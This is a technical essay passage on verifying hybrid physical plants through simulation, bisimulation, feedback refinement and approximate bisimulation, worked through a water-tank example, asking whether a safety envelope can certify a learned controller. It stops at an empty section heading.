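# Compositional bisimulation for hybrid plants: can a rule-based safety envelope certify a learned controller?

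## Hybrid plants, controllers and what it means to stay safe

A hybrid plant is a physical process that changes continuously and also switches between separate modes of operation. In a water tank, for example, the level rises and falls smoothly, while the inlet valve is either open or closed. *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996) introduces the subject with another example, a car engine with microprocessor-controlled fuel injection. A controller reads the state of the plant and issues commands to it. The plant and controller form a closed loop when they run together and each affects the other. To stay safe, the plant must avoid certain states for as long as it runs, such as the tank overflowing or the engine overheating.

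Engineers used to write controllers as explicit rules or derive them from equations. Increasingly they train them instead, usually as neural networks, and training can give good performance without any proof about the worst case. One response is to leave the learned controller unchanged and surround it with a safety envelope, fixed rules that replace any command they do not permit. Can one prove that such an envelope keeps a hybrid plant safe? And can one do so by proving results about simplified models of the plant's parts, then carrying them over to the whole plant? Computer scientists and control engineers have each worked on parts of such a proof, and both start from much the same model of the plant.

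### The hybrid automaton

That model is the hybrid automaton. It has a finite list of real-valued variables, such as a temperature or a level, and a finite graph whose nodes are the modes and whose edges are the possible switches between them. Each mode has a flow condition, often a differential equation, which governs how the variables change while the plant stays in that mode, and an invariant condition, which must hold for the plant to remain there. Each edge has a jump condition with two parts, a guard (when the switch may happen) and a reset (what values the variables take just afterwards).

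Henzinger illustrates this with a thermostat. With the heater off, the temperature x falls according to dx/dt = −0.1x; with the heater on, it follows dx/dt = 5 − 0.1x. The guard for switching on is x < 19, and the invariant condition of the "off" mode is x ≥ 18. A guard permits a switch and an invariant condition forces one, so the heater may come on once the temperature drops below 19 degrees and must come on by 18. This gap allows for a real thermostat that does not switch at an exactly known temperature.

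The temperature stays the same when the thermostat switches. Henzinger's example of a reset that does change a variable is a train on a circular track, where x is the train's distance from a crossing gate. When the train is 100 metres past the gate, x jumps from −100 to some value between 1,900 and 4,900, because the train is now approaching the gate again.

Many proof methods in computer science apply only to systems that move in discrete steps. Henzinger therefore converts the automaton into a transition system, a set of states (possibly infinite) with labelled moves between them. A state is a mode together with a value for every variable. A jump becomes an instantaneous move labelled with an event. A time step is labelled with a duration, and it connects two states in the same mode if a smooth curve of that duration runs from one to the other and satisfies the mode's flow and invariant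 conditions along the way. The transition system keeps only the start, end and duration of each curve. This loses no information needed for safety, because every point along the curve is itself the end of a shorter time step.

### A tank with one valve

This example adapts a tank that Frehse, Han and Krogh used in 2004. The water level must stay between 2 and 10 metres. It rises when the inlet valve is open and falls when the valve is closed, in both cases by 0.2 to 0.5 metres a minute. Nobody controls the exact rate, which may vary within the minute. Once a minute, the controller chooses whether the valve is open or closed.

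The tank is a hybrid automaton with two modes, Open and Closed, and two variables, the level x and a clock t. In Open, x changes at any rate between 0.2 and 0.5, and in Closed, at any rate between −0.5 and −0.2. The clock runs at rate 1 in both. Both modes have the invariant t ≤ 1, and every jump has the guard t = 1, resets t to 0 and leaves x unchanged. A jump from either mode may lead to either mode, and a jump from Open to Open means that the valve stays open for another minute. The plant alone allows both jumps every time, and adding a controller removes one of them. The unsafe states are those with x below 2 or above 10.

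### Reachable states and undecidability

A state is reachable if some finite sequence of jumps and time steps leads to it from an initial state, and the closed loop is safe if no unsafe state is reachable.

Suppose a written rule opens the tank's valve if the level is below 6 metres and closes it otherwise. If the level starts at exactly 6 metres, it lies between 5.5 and 5.8 metres after one minute and between 5.7 and 6.3 after two. The valve then opens for levels in the lower part of that interval, below 6, and closes for the rest. Following the two parts separately gives a range from 5.5 up to 6.5 after three minutes, and the same range after four. The range stays the same from then on, so the tank remains safe indefinitely.

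Reachability is undecidable for hybrid automata in general, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every automaton. The proof that Henzinger cites uses two-counter machines, which are simple programs that add to, subtract from and test two whole-number counters. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program of this kind halts. Hybrid automata can simulate these programs, so an algorithm that decided reachability could also decide whether they halt.

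*What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) studies automata whose variables, like the level in the tank, change at any rate within a fixed range. Reachability is decidable for these automata if they never compare two variables with different ranges of rates, and if a variable receives a fresh value whenever its range of rates changes. Reachability becomes undecidable if either restriction is dropped. Even adding a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause and keep its reading, to an automaton with ordinary clocks is enough to make it undecidable. The tank breaks the restriction on fresh values, because the level does not jump when the valve moves. This one tank is easy to settle by hand, but no general procedure exists for the family it belongs to.

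It is still possible to prove safety without computing the reachable states exactly. One way is to propose an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. (This differs from the invariant condition of a single mode, which the plant can escape by jumping. In *Abstraction of Elementary Hybrid Systems by Variable Transformation* (2014), an "invariant" is any set containing all the reachable states, and one that the system never leaves is an "inductive invariant".) The proof then consists of the three checks listed in *Generalized Property-Directed Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2019): the set contains every initial state, every move from inside it ends inside it, and it contains no unsafe state.

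For the tank under the written rule, the following set passes:

- in Open, 5.5 ≤ x ≤ 6 + 0.5t
- in Closed, 6 − 0.5t ≤ x ≤ 6.5

The invariant has to include the clock. The simpler set "x between 5.5 and 6.5" fails the second check because it includes a state with the valve open, the level at 6.4 and a full minute still to run, from which the level can climb to 6.9. The system never reaches that state, but the check covers every state in the set. Finding a set that passes is the difficult part, but according to *Computing Semi-algebraic Invariants for Polynomial Dynamical Systems* (2011), a strong enough invariant proves safety without the need to solve the differential equations.

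The other method is to compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every state the plant can reach and possibly others. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) describes the usual procedure, which encloses everything the plant can reach by flowing within a mode, then everything it can reach from there by jumping, and repeats up to some limit on time and on the number of jumps. If the enclosure contains no unsafe states, the plant is safe up to that limit. The limit can be removed if a step adds no new states, as happened with the tank at the fourth minute, because the over-approximation is then an invariant.

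This method can raise false alarms. Suppose an analysis of the tank encloses the level after two minutes between 5.7 and 6.3 metres, but drops the connection between the level and the command, and so applies both commands to the whole interval. The enclosure then grows by half a metre at each end every minute. By the tenth minute it runs from 1.7 to 10.3 metres, which includes unsafe levels below 2 and above 10, though the real level always stays between 5.5 and 6.5. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that failing to certify a controller does not show that it is unsafe.

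Kresse and colleagues also point out that a state can be safe in itself and yet have no available command that keeps the plant safe afterwards, like a car that has not yet hit an obstacle but is going too fast to stop. The tank avoids this problem only because its valve responds at once. If closing the valve took a minute to have any effect, the tank would overflow whenever the valve was still open at 9.9 metres. Checking each command against only the next state is therefore not enough in general, and a safety argument has to cover the closed loop over time.

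### What changes when the controller is learned

The written rule for the tank fits on one line, and the proof used that line. When a trained neural network replaces the rule, people tend to say that the controller's behaviour cannot be written down in advance. This description covers three quite different situations, and a proof can use different facts in each.

In the mildest case, the network is fixed and engineers can see every weight, but the function is too complicated to analyse. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that even for a single pass through a network with one hidden layer and one output, it is NP-hard to decide whether some permitted input produces an output in a given range. (NP-hard problems are ones for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.) The problem becomes harder when the network runs in a loop. Schilling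 and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, built a network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers that carries out one step of a two-counter machine. Their plant only takes the network's output as its next state. Running the loop therefore runs the machine's program, so reachability is undecidable even with this simple plant. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that with a nonlinear plant the problem is undecidable whatever the controller.

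These are worst-case results, and particular networks do get verified, but verification also has practical limits. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) improve on earlier tools in *Closing the Loop* but still call scalability the central obstacle, because the best solvers cannot yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of autonomous systems.

A controller can also be unknown at design time. The people who build and certify the tank may have to finish before anyone has trained the network, or a supplier may deliver it sealed. Here there are no weights to analyse, however good the tools. What remains is the interface: whatever the controller turns out to be, it issues open or closed, once a minute. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove safety under roughly these conditions, with a design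 that uses no internal information about the controller. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning computers coupled to physical processes.)

Finally, the controller may keep learning while it runs, so a proof about the network may no longer hold after an update. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates "learned AI", which is static once in service, from "learning AI", which adapts in operation. Each version of a learned system can go through safety assurance, although the FAA concedes that nobody can trace the weights of a large network back to the requirements they are meant to satisfy. A learning system cannot be qualified version by version, so the assurance has to address the learning itself. The FAA regards this form of assurance as a research topic.

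### A safe loop and a safe controller

Suppose a poorly trained network always issues the command "open". If the level starts at 6 metres, the tank overflows after 8 to 20 minutes. If a rule between the network and the valve closes the valve whenever another minute of inflow could take the level past 10 metres, the tank no longer overflows, even though the network has not improved. Mehmood and colleagues observed the same thing in simulated groups of F-16 aircraft steered by neural networks. Two aircraft collided when the networks flew them directly, but none did when a module checked the commands and fell back on stored safe ones. The networks still occasionally issued unsafe commands with the module in place.

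A controller that is safe in one plant can also be unsafe in another. The written rule with its threshold at 6 metres is safe in this tank, but in a tank whose level can rise by 5 metres a minute, the same rule allows an overflow from a level of 5.9 metres. Strictly speaking, safety is a property of the loop formed by controller and plant, and a "safe controller" is one that keeps a particular plant safe without help.

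Some properties belong to the network alone. For example, a verifier could check that the network never issues open above 9.5 metres and never issues closed below 2.5, without any model of the tank. Akinwande and colleagues call this open-loop verification, and it scales to much larger networks than closed-loop verification does. For the tank, that property and the known rates are enough to make the loop safe, but few plants allow so short an argument from the network's properties to the loop's safety. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, stress that even formally verified properties of a model give practical assurance only once someone has connected them to the requirements of the system around it.

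The claim that a safety envelope certifies a learned controller can therefore mean either that no unsafe state is reachable while the plant, controller and envelope run together, or that the controller would keep the plant safe without the envelope. A proof of the first claim may assume nothing about the network except that it outputs "open" or "closed" once a minute, and such a proof cannot establish the second. It does require a lot of information about the plant. The tank has only two variables and can be checked with arithmetic. For a plant with dozens of variables, the proof has to use a smaller model, and someone must first use a simulation relation to show that this model includes everything the plant can do.

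## Simulation and bisimulation: when a simpler model can stand in for the plant

A smaller model of a plant leaves out some detail. For the tank, an engineer might track only the approximate level. We can show that such a model still includes everything the plant can do by comparing the two systems move by move.

### Matching moves

Take two transition systems, a plant and a model, each with some initial states and some unsafe states. A simulation relation pairs states of the plant with states of the model (one state may have several partners) so that:

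- every initial state of the plant has a partner among the model's initial states
- every partner of an unsafe plant state is itself unsafe
- if the plant can move from p to p′, then from each partner of p the model has a move with the same label that ends in a partner of p′

When such a relation exists, the model simulates the plant. This differs from a computer simulation, which follows only one possible run at a time.

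The tank has a model with ten states: eight one-metre bands between 2 and 10 metres, plus "low" (below 2 metres) and "high" (above 10 metres). A level on the boundary between two bands belongs to the upper one, and a level of exactly 10 metres belongs to the band from 9 to 10. Once a minute, the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next one, up if the valve is open and down if it is closed.

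We pair each level with its band. From 5.7 metres, a minute with the valve open takes the tank to between 5.9 and 6.2 metres. The new level is in either the 5–6 band or the 6–7 band, and the model has a move to each. The same check works at every other level, because the level never changes by more than half a metre a minute. The model therefore simulates the tank as observed once a minute. The moments in between need no separate check here, because the level moves in only one direction during each minute, so if it is safe at the start and end of the minute, it is safe throughout.

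### Safety needs only one direction

If the model simulates the plant and can never reach an unsafe state, then the plant can never reach one either. Suppose the plant could, through a finite sequence of states p₀, p₁, …, pₙ, where p₀ is initial and pₙ is unsafe. The state p₀ has an initial partner m₀ in the model. The model can match the move from p₀ to p₁ by moving from m₀ to a partner m₁ of p₁, and it can match each later move in the same way, ending in a partner mₙ of pₙ. Since pₙ is unsafe, so is mₙ, which contradicts the assumption that the model can never reach an unsafe state.

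The written rule for the tank has its threshold at 6 metres, on the boundary between two bands, so the model can follow the same rule. A level of 6 metres puts the model in the 6–7 band, where the valve closes and the model either stays or drops to the 5–6 band. There the valve opens, and the model either stays or goes back up. It never leaves these two bands, so the tank's level stays between 5 and 7 metres indefinitely. Following the exact levels by hand gave a tighter range, 5.5 to 6.5 metres, but the model's range comes from checking only two states.

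The model can also make moves that the tank cannot. With the valve open, it can move from the 5–6 band to the 6–7 band within a minute, whereas a tank at 5.1 metres reaches at most 5.6 in that time. The proof does not require the plant to match the model's moves, so if the model is safe, these extra moves do not invalidate the conclusion that the plant is safe too.

### What the second direction adds

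A bisimulation is a single relation that works in both directions: partners agree on whether they are safe, and each system can match every move of the other. Two systems can simulate each other without being bisimilar, because each direction may use a different pairing. Consider two valves:

- The sound valve goes from "idle" to "ready" when it receives the command "start", and from "ready" to "shut" when it receives "close".
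- The faulty valve can do the same, but "start" may instead take it from "idle" to "jammed", where it has no further moves.

The faulty valve simulates the sound one, since it has every state and move that the sound valve has. The sound valve also simulates the faulty one. "Jammed" can be paired with "ready" because a jammed valve never moves again, so it has no moves to match. But no single pairing works in both directions. When the faulty valve jams, the sound valve can only respond by moving to "ready". The sound valve can then close, which the jammed valve cannot match.

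A model that only simulates the plant can give false alarms. Suppose the tank's limits were 5.4 and 6.6 metres. The tank would still be safe under the written rule, but the model would have to count the whole 5–6 band as unsafe because it contains unsafe levels such as 5.2, and the check would fail. This could not happen with a bisimilar model, because the proof above would also work in reverse, and every unsafe run of the model would correspond to an unsafe run of the plant.

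Bisimulation also preserves properties that depend on what can happen next. "After every start, it is possible to close the valve" is true of the sound valve and false of the faulty one, although each can match anything the other does. *Hybrid Automata and Bisimulations* (Casagrande, 2010) gives the general result that bisimilar systems satisfy exactly the same formulas of CTL*, a logic for statements about what must happen and what can happen. Simulation is enough for safety, which concerns what must never happen, but not for the availability of a fallback, which concerns what can happen.

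### Which plants have a finite bisimulation

Ideally, the plant would have a finite bisimilar model. A computer could check every state of that model, and the result, safe or unsafe, would also hold for the plant. Krishna and Trivedi (2015), in *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use finite bisimulations to show that several classes of hybrid automata are decidable. A finite model cannot keep the exact duration of each time step, since there are infinitely many durations. Casagrande explains that the bisimulations in this field are therefore usually "time-abstract", meaning they record that time passes but not how much.

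Timed automata are the best-known class. All their variables are clocks that run at rate 1. A jump either resets a clock to zero or leaves it unchanged, and the guards compare clocks, or the difference between two clocks, with fixed rational numbers. If those numbers are whole, two settings of the clocks are equivalent when they agree on the whole part of each clock, on which clocks show a whole number, and on the order of the fractional parts. The order determines which clock reaches its next whole number first. Readings above the largest number in the guards all count as the same. The automaton compares the tank's clock only with 1, so the clock's readings fall into four classes: 0, between 0 and 1, 1, and more than 1.

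O-minimal hybrid automata allow much richer motion. A logical theory is o-minimal if every set of real numbers that its formulas can define is a finite union of points and intervals. Arithmetic with the exponential function qualifies. Bérard, Bouyer and Jugé (2018) point out in *Finite Bisimulations for Dynamical Systems with Overlapping Trajectories* that adding the sine function breaks the condition, because sine is zero at infinitely many separate points. Sine restricted to one full period is allowed. An o-minimal automaton describes all its flows and conditions in one such theory, and every jump must reset all variables to values that do not depend on the old ones. Lafferriere, Pappas and Sastry (2000) proved in *O-Minimal Hybrid Systems* that these automata always have finite bisimulations. Casagrande notes that a method for computing one is guaranteed only when the theory is decidable.

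Under the condition on jumps, nothing that happened in one mode affects the next. Casagrande's example is a thermostat that switches on at exactly 15 degrees and off at exactly 20. Each switch has a fixed temperature, so resetting the temperature to that value changes nothing. Henzinger's thermostat does not meet the condition, because it may come on at various temperatures and the switch leaves the temperature unchanged.

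*Discrete Abstractions of Hybrid Systems* describes a general need to restrict either the continuous motion, as timed automata do, or the jumps, as o-minimal automata do. Most plants satisfy neither restriction. Water stays in the tank when the valve moves, and a car keeps its speed at the moment the driver brakes. The motion in each mode is also more complicated than a clock's.

A later class, STORMED automata, drops the condition that jumps must erase the past and instead requires every flow and jump to progress in one fixed direction between fixed limits. *Model Checking Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillators* (2015) applies this class to implanted devices that correct the heart's rhythm. But the restriction limits the number of jumps in a run, so it rules out the tank, whose valve must keep switching indefinitely.

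A plant can have a finite bisimulation even if its class does not guarantee one, and the tank is an example. If we observe the tank once a minute and stop at the first unsafe level, we can divide the safe levels into the 81 exact tenths of a metre from 2.0 to 10.0 and the 80 gaps between them. The smallest and largest changes in a minute, 0.2 and 0.5 metres, are both whole numbers of tenths. Any two levels in the same gap can therefore reach the same tenths and gaps after a minute, so the division is a bisimulation.

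This result is fragile because it depends on the tank's exact rates. The standard method for finding a bisimulation, partition refinement, starts from the safe and unsafe sets and splits any set in which only some states can move into another set. Henzinger and Majumdar note that refinement terminates on timed automata but not on all rectangular automata, the family that includes the tank. If the tank's top rate were √0.2 metres a minute (about 0.447) instead of 0.5, the splitting would never end, because each split puts a new boundary 0.2 or √0.2 metres from an old one, and no finite grid contains them all. Nobody can measure a flow of water precisely enough to know which case applies.

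The ten-state model still simulates the tank after this change, because it relies only on the level changing by less than a metre a minute. Henzinger, Henzinger and Kopke (1996) found the same contrast more generally in *Computing Simulations on Finite and Infinite Graphs*. Rectangular automata with two variables have finite simulation relations even where bisimulation would need infinitely many classes. Casagrande doubts that infinitely fine distinctions matter in practice, since no thermostat depends on a millionth of a degree. Approximate bisimulation builds on this idea by allowing a small, bounded error between plant and model.

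### A fallback that the plant does not have

So far, a command from the controller and a variation in the flow of water have both counted as moves. The difference between them matters for a safety envelope, because it chooses the command but has to handle any variation in the flow.

Suppose the tank's valve can jam open. A jammed tank has only one command left, "open", and its level keeps rising. The ten-state model does not include jamming, but it still simulates this tank because every move of the jammed tank is an "open" move that the model can match.

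In the model, a simple fallback prevents overflow by closing the valve whenever the level is in the top band. In the real tank, a valve that has jammed at 9.3 metres cannot close, and the tank overflows within four minutes. The simulation proof still holds, but it is no longer useful. The fallback rules out "open" and the jammed tank has no "close", so the combined system formally has no next move. Because it has stopped, it never reaches an unsafe state and counts as safe, even though the water in the real tank keeps rising.

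Whether ordinary simulation catches the fault depends on how engineers describe it. If they instead described a jammed valve as one that accepts the command "close" but lets the level rise anyway, simulation would fail, as it should, because the model has no "close" move that raises the level by a band.

Bisimulation would expose the missing command in either version, because the plant would also have to match the model's "close". But few plants have a finite bisimulation, and the time-abstract kind is unreliable for control. In *O-Minimal Hybrid Reachability Games*, Bouyer, Brihaye and Chevalier (2010) treated control as a game between a controller and its environment. They constructed a hybrid system with two bisimilar states where the controller can force a win from only one of them. This cannot happen in finite games or timed automata. For o-minimal systems, they used a finer comparison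 based on the sequence of regions the plant passes through as time elapses. *Deciding the synthesis problem for hybrid games through bisimulation* (2024) showed that bisimulation also works for control in games where every variable has a constant rate in each mode and receives a fresh value when the rate changes. Each such game is bisimilar to a game on a timed automaton.

### Alternating simulation

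Alternating simulation treats the controller's choices and the plant's responses separately. Suppose plant state p is paired with model state m. For every command available in m, there must be a command available in p such that every state the plant might then reach is paired with a state the model might reach under its own command. *A Simpler Alternative* (2022) describes this as the controller having at least as much power in the plant as in the model, and the environment having at least as much power in the model as in the plant.

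The jammed tank fails this test. At 9.7 metres, its partner in the model is the top band, where closing the valve guarantees that the level will not rise. The jammed tank's only command is "open", which may take it to 10.2 metres, and no result of closing the valve in the model corresponds to that. To repair the relation, engineers have to add jamming to the model. The model will then correctly show that this valve alone cannot keep the tank safe and that another way to stop the inflow is needed, such as a second valve upstream.

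An alternating simulation guarantees that any controller designed for the model has a counterpart that works on the plant. In *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015) raise two objections to alternating simulation, both about building that counterpart in practice.

They call one of them the state information issue. The command may depend on the plant's exact state, but a real controller often receives only an approximate reading. In their example, two plant states have the same partner in the model, so a controller that receives only the partner cannot distinguish them. In one state, command 1 moves the plant onwards and command 0 leaves it where it is, while in the other the effects are reversed. An alternating simulation exists because each state has a command that works, but no single command works in both.

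The refinement complexity issue concerns how much the plant's controller must remember. Alternating simulation requires only that some partner of the plant's new state be among the model's possible next states, and the plant's controller may have to work out which one. In the paper's second example, one plant state has two partners in the model, which correspond to different previous states of the plant. The model's controller issues a different command in each, so the plant's controller has to remember the previous state, even though the model's controller needs no memory. In general, the plant's controller has to store the whole model and consult it at every step, and such models can have millions of states and billions of transitions.

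### Feedback refinement relations

The alternative that Reissig and colleagues propose is the feedback refinement relation. It gives every plant state at least one partner, and for every plant state p and partner m it requires that:

- every command available in m is also available in p
- if the plant and the model receive the same command, every partner of every state the plant might reach is among the states the model might reach

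Requiring the same command on both sides removes the state information issue, because the controller no longer has to choose a plant command based on the exact state. Requiring every partner to appear, not just one, removes the need for memory. For example, if a level sensor can be wrong by 0.1 metres, a level of 8.95 metres may read as either the 8–9 band or the 9–10 band, so both bands are its partners. Because the model must include both, it covers whichever band the controller receives.

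To work on the plant, a controller designed for the model then needs only a quantizer, which converts measurements into states of the model. Reissig and colleagues prove that every behaviour of the resulting closed loop is also a behaviour of the model under the same controller. They also prove the converse, that if this holds for every controller that can run with the model, the relation must be a feedback refinement relation. They tested the method on path planning for a vehicle and on an aircraft landing. *CSymPlan* (2026) uses the same two conditions to plan the movements of robot arms.

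The ten-state model meets both conditions for a tank with a sound valve and an exact sensor, because both commands are always available and each band's list of next bands includes every band the level can reach next. If a plant accepts every command in every state, the requirement about available commands holds automatically. If each plant state also has exactly one partner, the conditions reduce to ordinary simulation with commands as labels.

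All of this compares the plant and the model only at the moments when the controller acts. The tank's level cannot leave the safe range and return within a minute, but the state of another plant may. *Scalable and Approximation-free Symbolic Control for Unknown Euler-Lagrange Systems* (2025), which deals with mechanical systems such as robots, therefore adds a safety margin of ūh/2 + η, where ū is the bound on the input, h is the time between samples, and η is the width of the model's grid. The first term is half of the most that the input can add up to between two samples.

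The stricter conditions can force the model to include more possible next cells for each command. *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (Calbert, Girard and Jungers, 2024) gives an example with overlapping cells, in which one command needs only 4 possible next cells under alternating simulation but 15 once the model has to list every partner. If the same command is used throughout a cell and nearby states of the plant drift apart under it, the model also has to allow for so many outcomes that it may no longer contain any safe strategy. Calbert and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the relation according to what the real controller can measure and store.

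### Why an envelope needs the same command on both sides

A safety envelope can decide whether to allow the learned controller's command by looking it up in a table computed from the model. The lookup is useful only if the command has the same effect in the plant as in the model, and alternating simulation does not guarantee this.

If someone wired the tank's valve backwards, so that "open" closed it and "close" opened it, the ten-state model would still have an alternating simulation with the tank, because each command in the model would have the opposite command as its counterpart in the tank. But if the level were 9.9 metres and the network issued "close", the envelope would pass the command on, because the table permits "close" in the top band. The valve would open, and a minute later the level would be at least 10.1 metres. A feedback refinement relation rules this tank out, because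 "close" has a result in the tank that the model does not list.

*Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (Meyer, Girard and Witrant, 2017) uses feedback refinement in a form that suits an envelope well. Its safety controller gives a set of permitted commands for each state. A command is permitted only if every possible next state is safe and has at least one permitted command. For the ten-state model, the largest such table permits only "open" in the bottom band, only "close" in the top band, and both in the six bands between. The paper shows that the same table is a safety controller for the plant when each level gets the commands permitted for its band. The guarantee holds however the choice among permitted commands is made, so a network may issue "open" at 5.2 metres and "close" at 5.3, although both levels are in the same band.

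If only an alternating simulation is available, engineers can add an interface in front of the plant to convert each of the model's commands into a suitable command for the plant. Calbert and colleagues construct such an interface and prove that it and the plant together have a feedback refinement relation with the model. For the backwards valve, the interface would swap the two commands. The network has to issue the model's commands, and the envelope has to check them before the interface converts them.

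## Approximate bisimulation: bounding the error of the simpler model

The tank's exact bisimulation depends on the ratio between two flow rates, which nobody can measure exactly. Girard, Julius and Pappas (2007), in *Approximate Simulation Relations for Hybrid Systems*, object to exact matching for a similar reason. Engineers observe a continuous plant through real-valued and often noisy measurements, so a relation that fails at the smallest difference between plant and model is of little use. They instead let the outputs of the two systems differ by a bounded amount, called the precision. The model can then also be much simpler, because it need not reproduce every detail of the plant's motion.

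### Precision and the enlarged unsafe set

Suppose every state of the plant and of the model has an output, such as the water level, and that we can measure the distance between two outputs. An approximate simulation with precision δ keeps an ordinary simulation's conditions on initial states and moves, but replaces the condition on unsafe states with a requirement that the outputs of partners are at most δ apart. Matching moves always lead from partners to partners, so the outputs stay within δ of each other however many moves are made. A precision of zero gives exact simulation. An approximate bisimulation also requires the plant to be able to match every move of the model.

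A safe model no longer guarantees a safe plant, because the plant's output may differ from the model's by up to δ. The model must therefore avoid the unsafe set enlarged by δ in every direction. With a precision of 0.3 metres, the model's level must stay between 2.3 and 9.7 metres to show that the tank's level stays between 2 and 10. If the model reaches 9.8 metres, the check is inconclusive, because the tank may be overflowing or may have half a metre to spare. A precision above 4 metres would leave the model no permitted level.

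Some simplifications have no useful precision. Suppose a model of the tank replaces the range of rates, 0.2 to 0.5 metres a minute, with the average, 0.35. If the valve opens and closes in alternate minutes, the model returns to its starting level every two minutes, but the tank may gain 0.5 metres and lose only 0.2 in that time. After 20 minutes the two levels can be 3 metres apart, and nothing in the tank's dynamics reduces the difference.

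### Bisimulation functions

A bisimulation function makes this idea of pulling back together precise. Take a plant that follows dx/dt = f(x, u), where u is the input, and compare two runs of it: x(t) with input u(t), and x′(t) with input u′(t). Girard (2007), in *A Composition Theorem for Bisimulation Functions*, defines a bisimulation function as a smooth, non-negative function V of two states that satisfies two inequalities, for some λ > 0 and γ ≥ 0:

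- ‖x − x′‖ ≤ V(x, x′)
- dV/dt ≤ −λV(x, x′) + γ‖u − u′‖, whatever the two states and the two inputs

The first inequality means that any bound on V also bounds the distance between the runs. The second makes V decay at rate λ, apart from a contribution from the difference between the inputs, weighted by γ.

The bound on the distance follows in a few lines. Let M be the largest difference between the two inputs at any time, and V₀ the value of V at the start. Then dV/dt is at most −λV + γM. Now consider the function

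η(t) = e^(−λt)V₀ + (γ/λ)M.

Differentiating it gives dη/dt = −λη + γM, which is the same expression with equality. Since η starts at or above V, and V can rise no faster than η wherever the two meet, V never overtakes η. Therefore

‖x(t) − x′(t)‖ ≤ e^(−λt)V₀ + (γ/λ)M.

The effect of the starting states dies away, and the effect of the inputs never exceeds (γ/λ)M.

For example, suppose a tank drains at a rate proportional to its level, so that dx/dt = −2x + u, where x is the level in metres, u is the inflow and time is in minutes. Let V be |x − x′|. Subtracting one run's equation from the other's gives de/dt = −2e + (u − u′) for the difference e = x − x′, so λ is 2 and γ is 1. (V is not smooth at zero, but solving the equation for e gives the same bound.) If the inflows differ by at most 0.4, the eventual error is at most 0.4/2 = 0.2 metres. Two levels that start 1 metre apart are within 0.34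 metres after one minute and 0.22 after two. No smaller eventual bound is possible, because under constant inflows of 12 and 12.4 the levels settle at 6 and 6.2 metres.

So far we have used V to compare the plant with itself. We can also compare the plant with a finite model, which we get by rounding. Suppose the drained tank's level stays between 0 and 10 metres, the inflow has a few fixed settings, and the controller chooses one every 21 seconds. Under equal inflows, the gap between two levels halves in about that time. The model has 101 states, one for each tenth of a metre. To find the next state, we calculate the level the tank would reach from the current state after 21 seconds and round it to the nearest tenth, which adds an error of at most 0.05 metres. If the tank and the model start within 0.1 metres of each other, the gap shrinks to at most 0.05 metres before rounding and is at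 most 0.1 metres afterwards. The two systems are therefore approximately bisimilar with precision 0.1. A small change in a flow rate could destroy an exact bisimulation, but it changes this precision only slightly.

The tank and the model receive the same command here, as a safety envelope requires. The bound also holds for every sequence of commands, so a proof can use it without assuming anything about how a learned controller chooses them.

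### Four conditions for a hybrid plant

A hybrid plant also jumps between modes, and a jump can change the error abruptly. Girard, Julius and Pappas deal with this by using a separate function V_l for each mode l. It compares a plant state with a model state, and it is never less than the distance between their outputs. It must not increase while both systems stay in the mode, provided that the model's disturbance may depend on the plant's. Each mode also has a number β_l, the largest value that V_l may take there. If "within β_l" means that V_l is at most β_l, the four conditions are:

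- **Mode invariants.** The model's invariant condition for mode l holds at every state within β_l of a state that satisfies the plant's.
- **Guards.** The model's guard for each jump out of l holds at every state within β_l of a state that satisfies the plant's guard.
- **Resets.** If the plant and the model are within β_l when they jump from l to l′, then for every value the plant's reset may produce, the model's reset can produce one within β_l′ of it.
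- **Initial states.** Every initial state of the plant in mode l has an initial state of the model within β_l.

The largest of these numbers is then the precision of an approximate simulation.

The conditions on invariants and guards ensure that the model can stay in a mode as long as the plant does and jump at the same moment, even though its variables differ slightly from the plant's. Henzinger's thermostat may stay off down to 18 degrees and may switch on below 19. With an allowed error of 0.1 degrees, its model must be able to stay off down to 17.9 degrees and switch on below 19.1. Engineers can always meet these conditions by widening the model's invariants and guards.

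The condition on resets is harder to meet because it links the error allowed in one mode to the error allowed in the next. Suppose a plant alternates between modes A and B and spends a minute in each. In A, a variable falls steadily from 2 to 1. The jump to B doubles it to 2, B holds it constant, and the jump back to A leaves it unchanged. If the model enters A at 2.01, it leaves at 1.01 and next enters A at 2.02. The error doubles with every cycle, so an initial error of 0.01 exceeds 10 after ten cycles. The jump to B requires β_B ≥ 2β_A, and the jump back requires β_A ≥ β_B. No positive numbers satisfy both, so no finite precision exists. In another plant, the error might shrink enough within the modes to offset such a reset, but the conditions ignore any shrinkage.

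Girard and colleagues describe three kinds of plant for which they can compute suitable numbers:

- If the modes never form a cycle, they compute the numbers in order, starting from the first mode.
- If every reset erases the old values, as in o-minimal automata, they compute each mode's number independently.
- If no reset increases the error, one number, found from the initial states, serves for every mode. The tank's resets are of this kind, because moving the valve leaves the level unchanged.

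The method also requires the plant and the model to have the same modes and the same jumps between them. Girard and colleagues define the distance between outputs in different modes as infinite. If the tank is in Open while its model is in Closed, the error is infinite however close the two levels are, so the precision can be finite only if the two systems always switch together. The method simplifies the motion within each mode but not the switching, so a plant with a thousand modes still needs a model with a thousand modes. Girard and colleagues left approximating the switching to later work.

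Even so, the simpler model can greatly reduce the computation. In one example, a robot moves in a plane under a controller with six modes. In each mode, the robot and its low-level controller have six continuous variables, while the model has only two position coordinates and moves at a constant velocity. An analysis of the full robot's reachable states did not terminate, but the model's reachable set was computed exactly. Enlarging that set by the precision, 0.4, showed that the robot always stays within a ring around the origin.

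### Incremental stability and what it excludes

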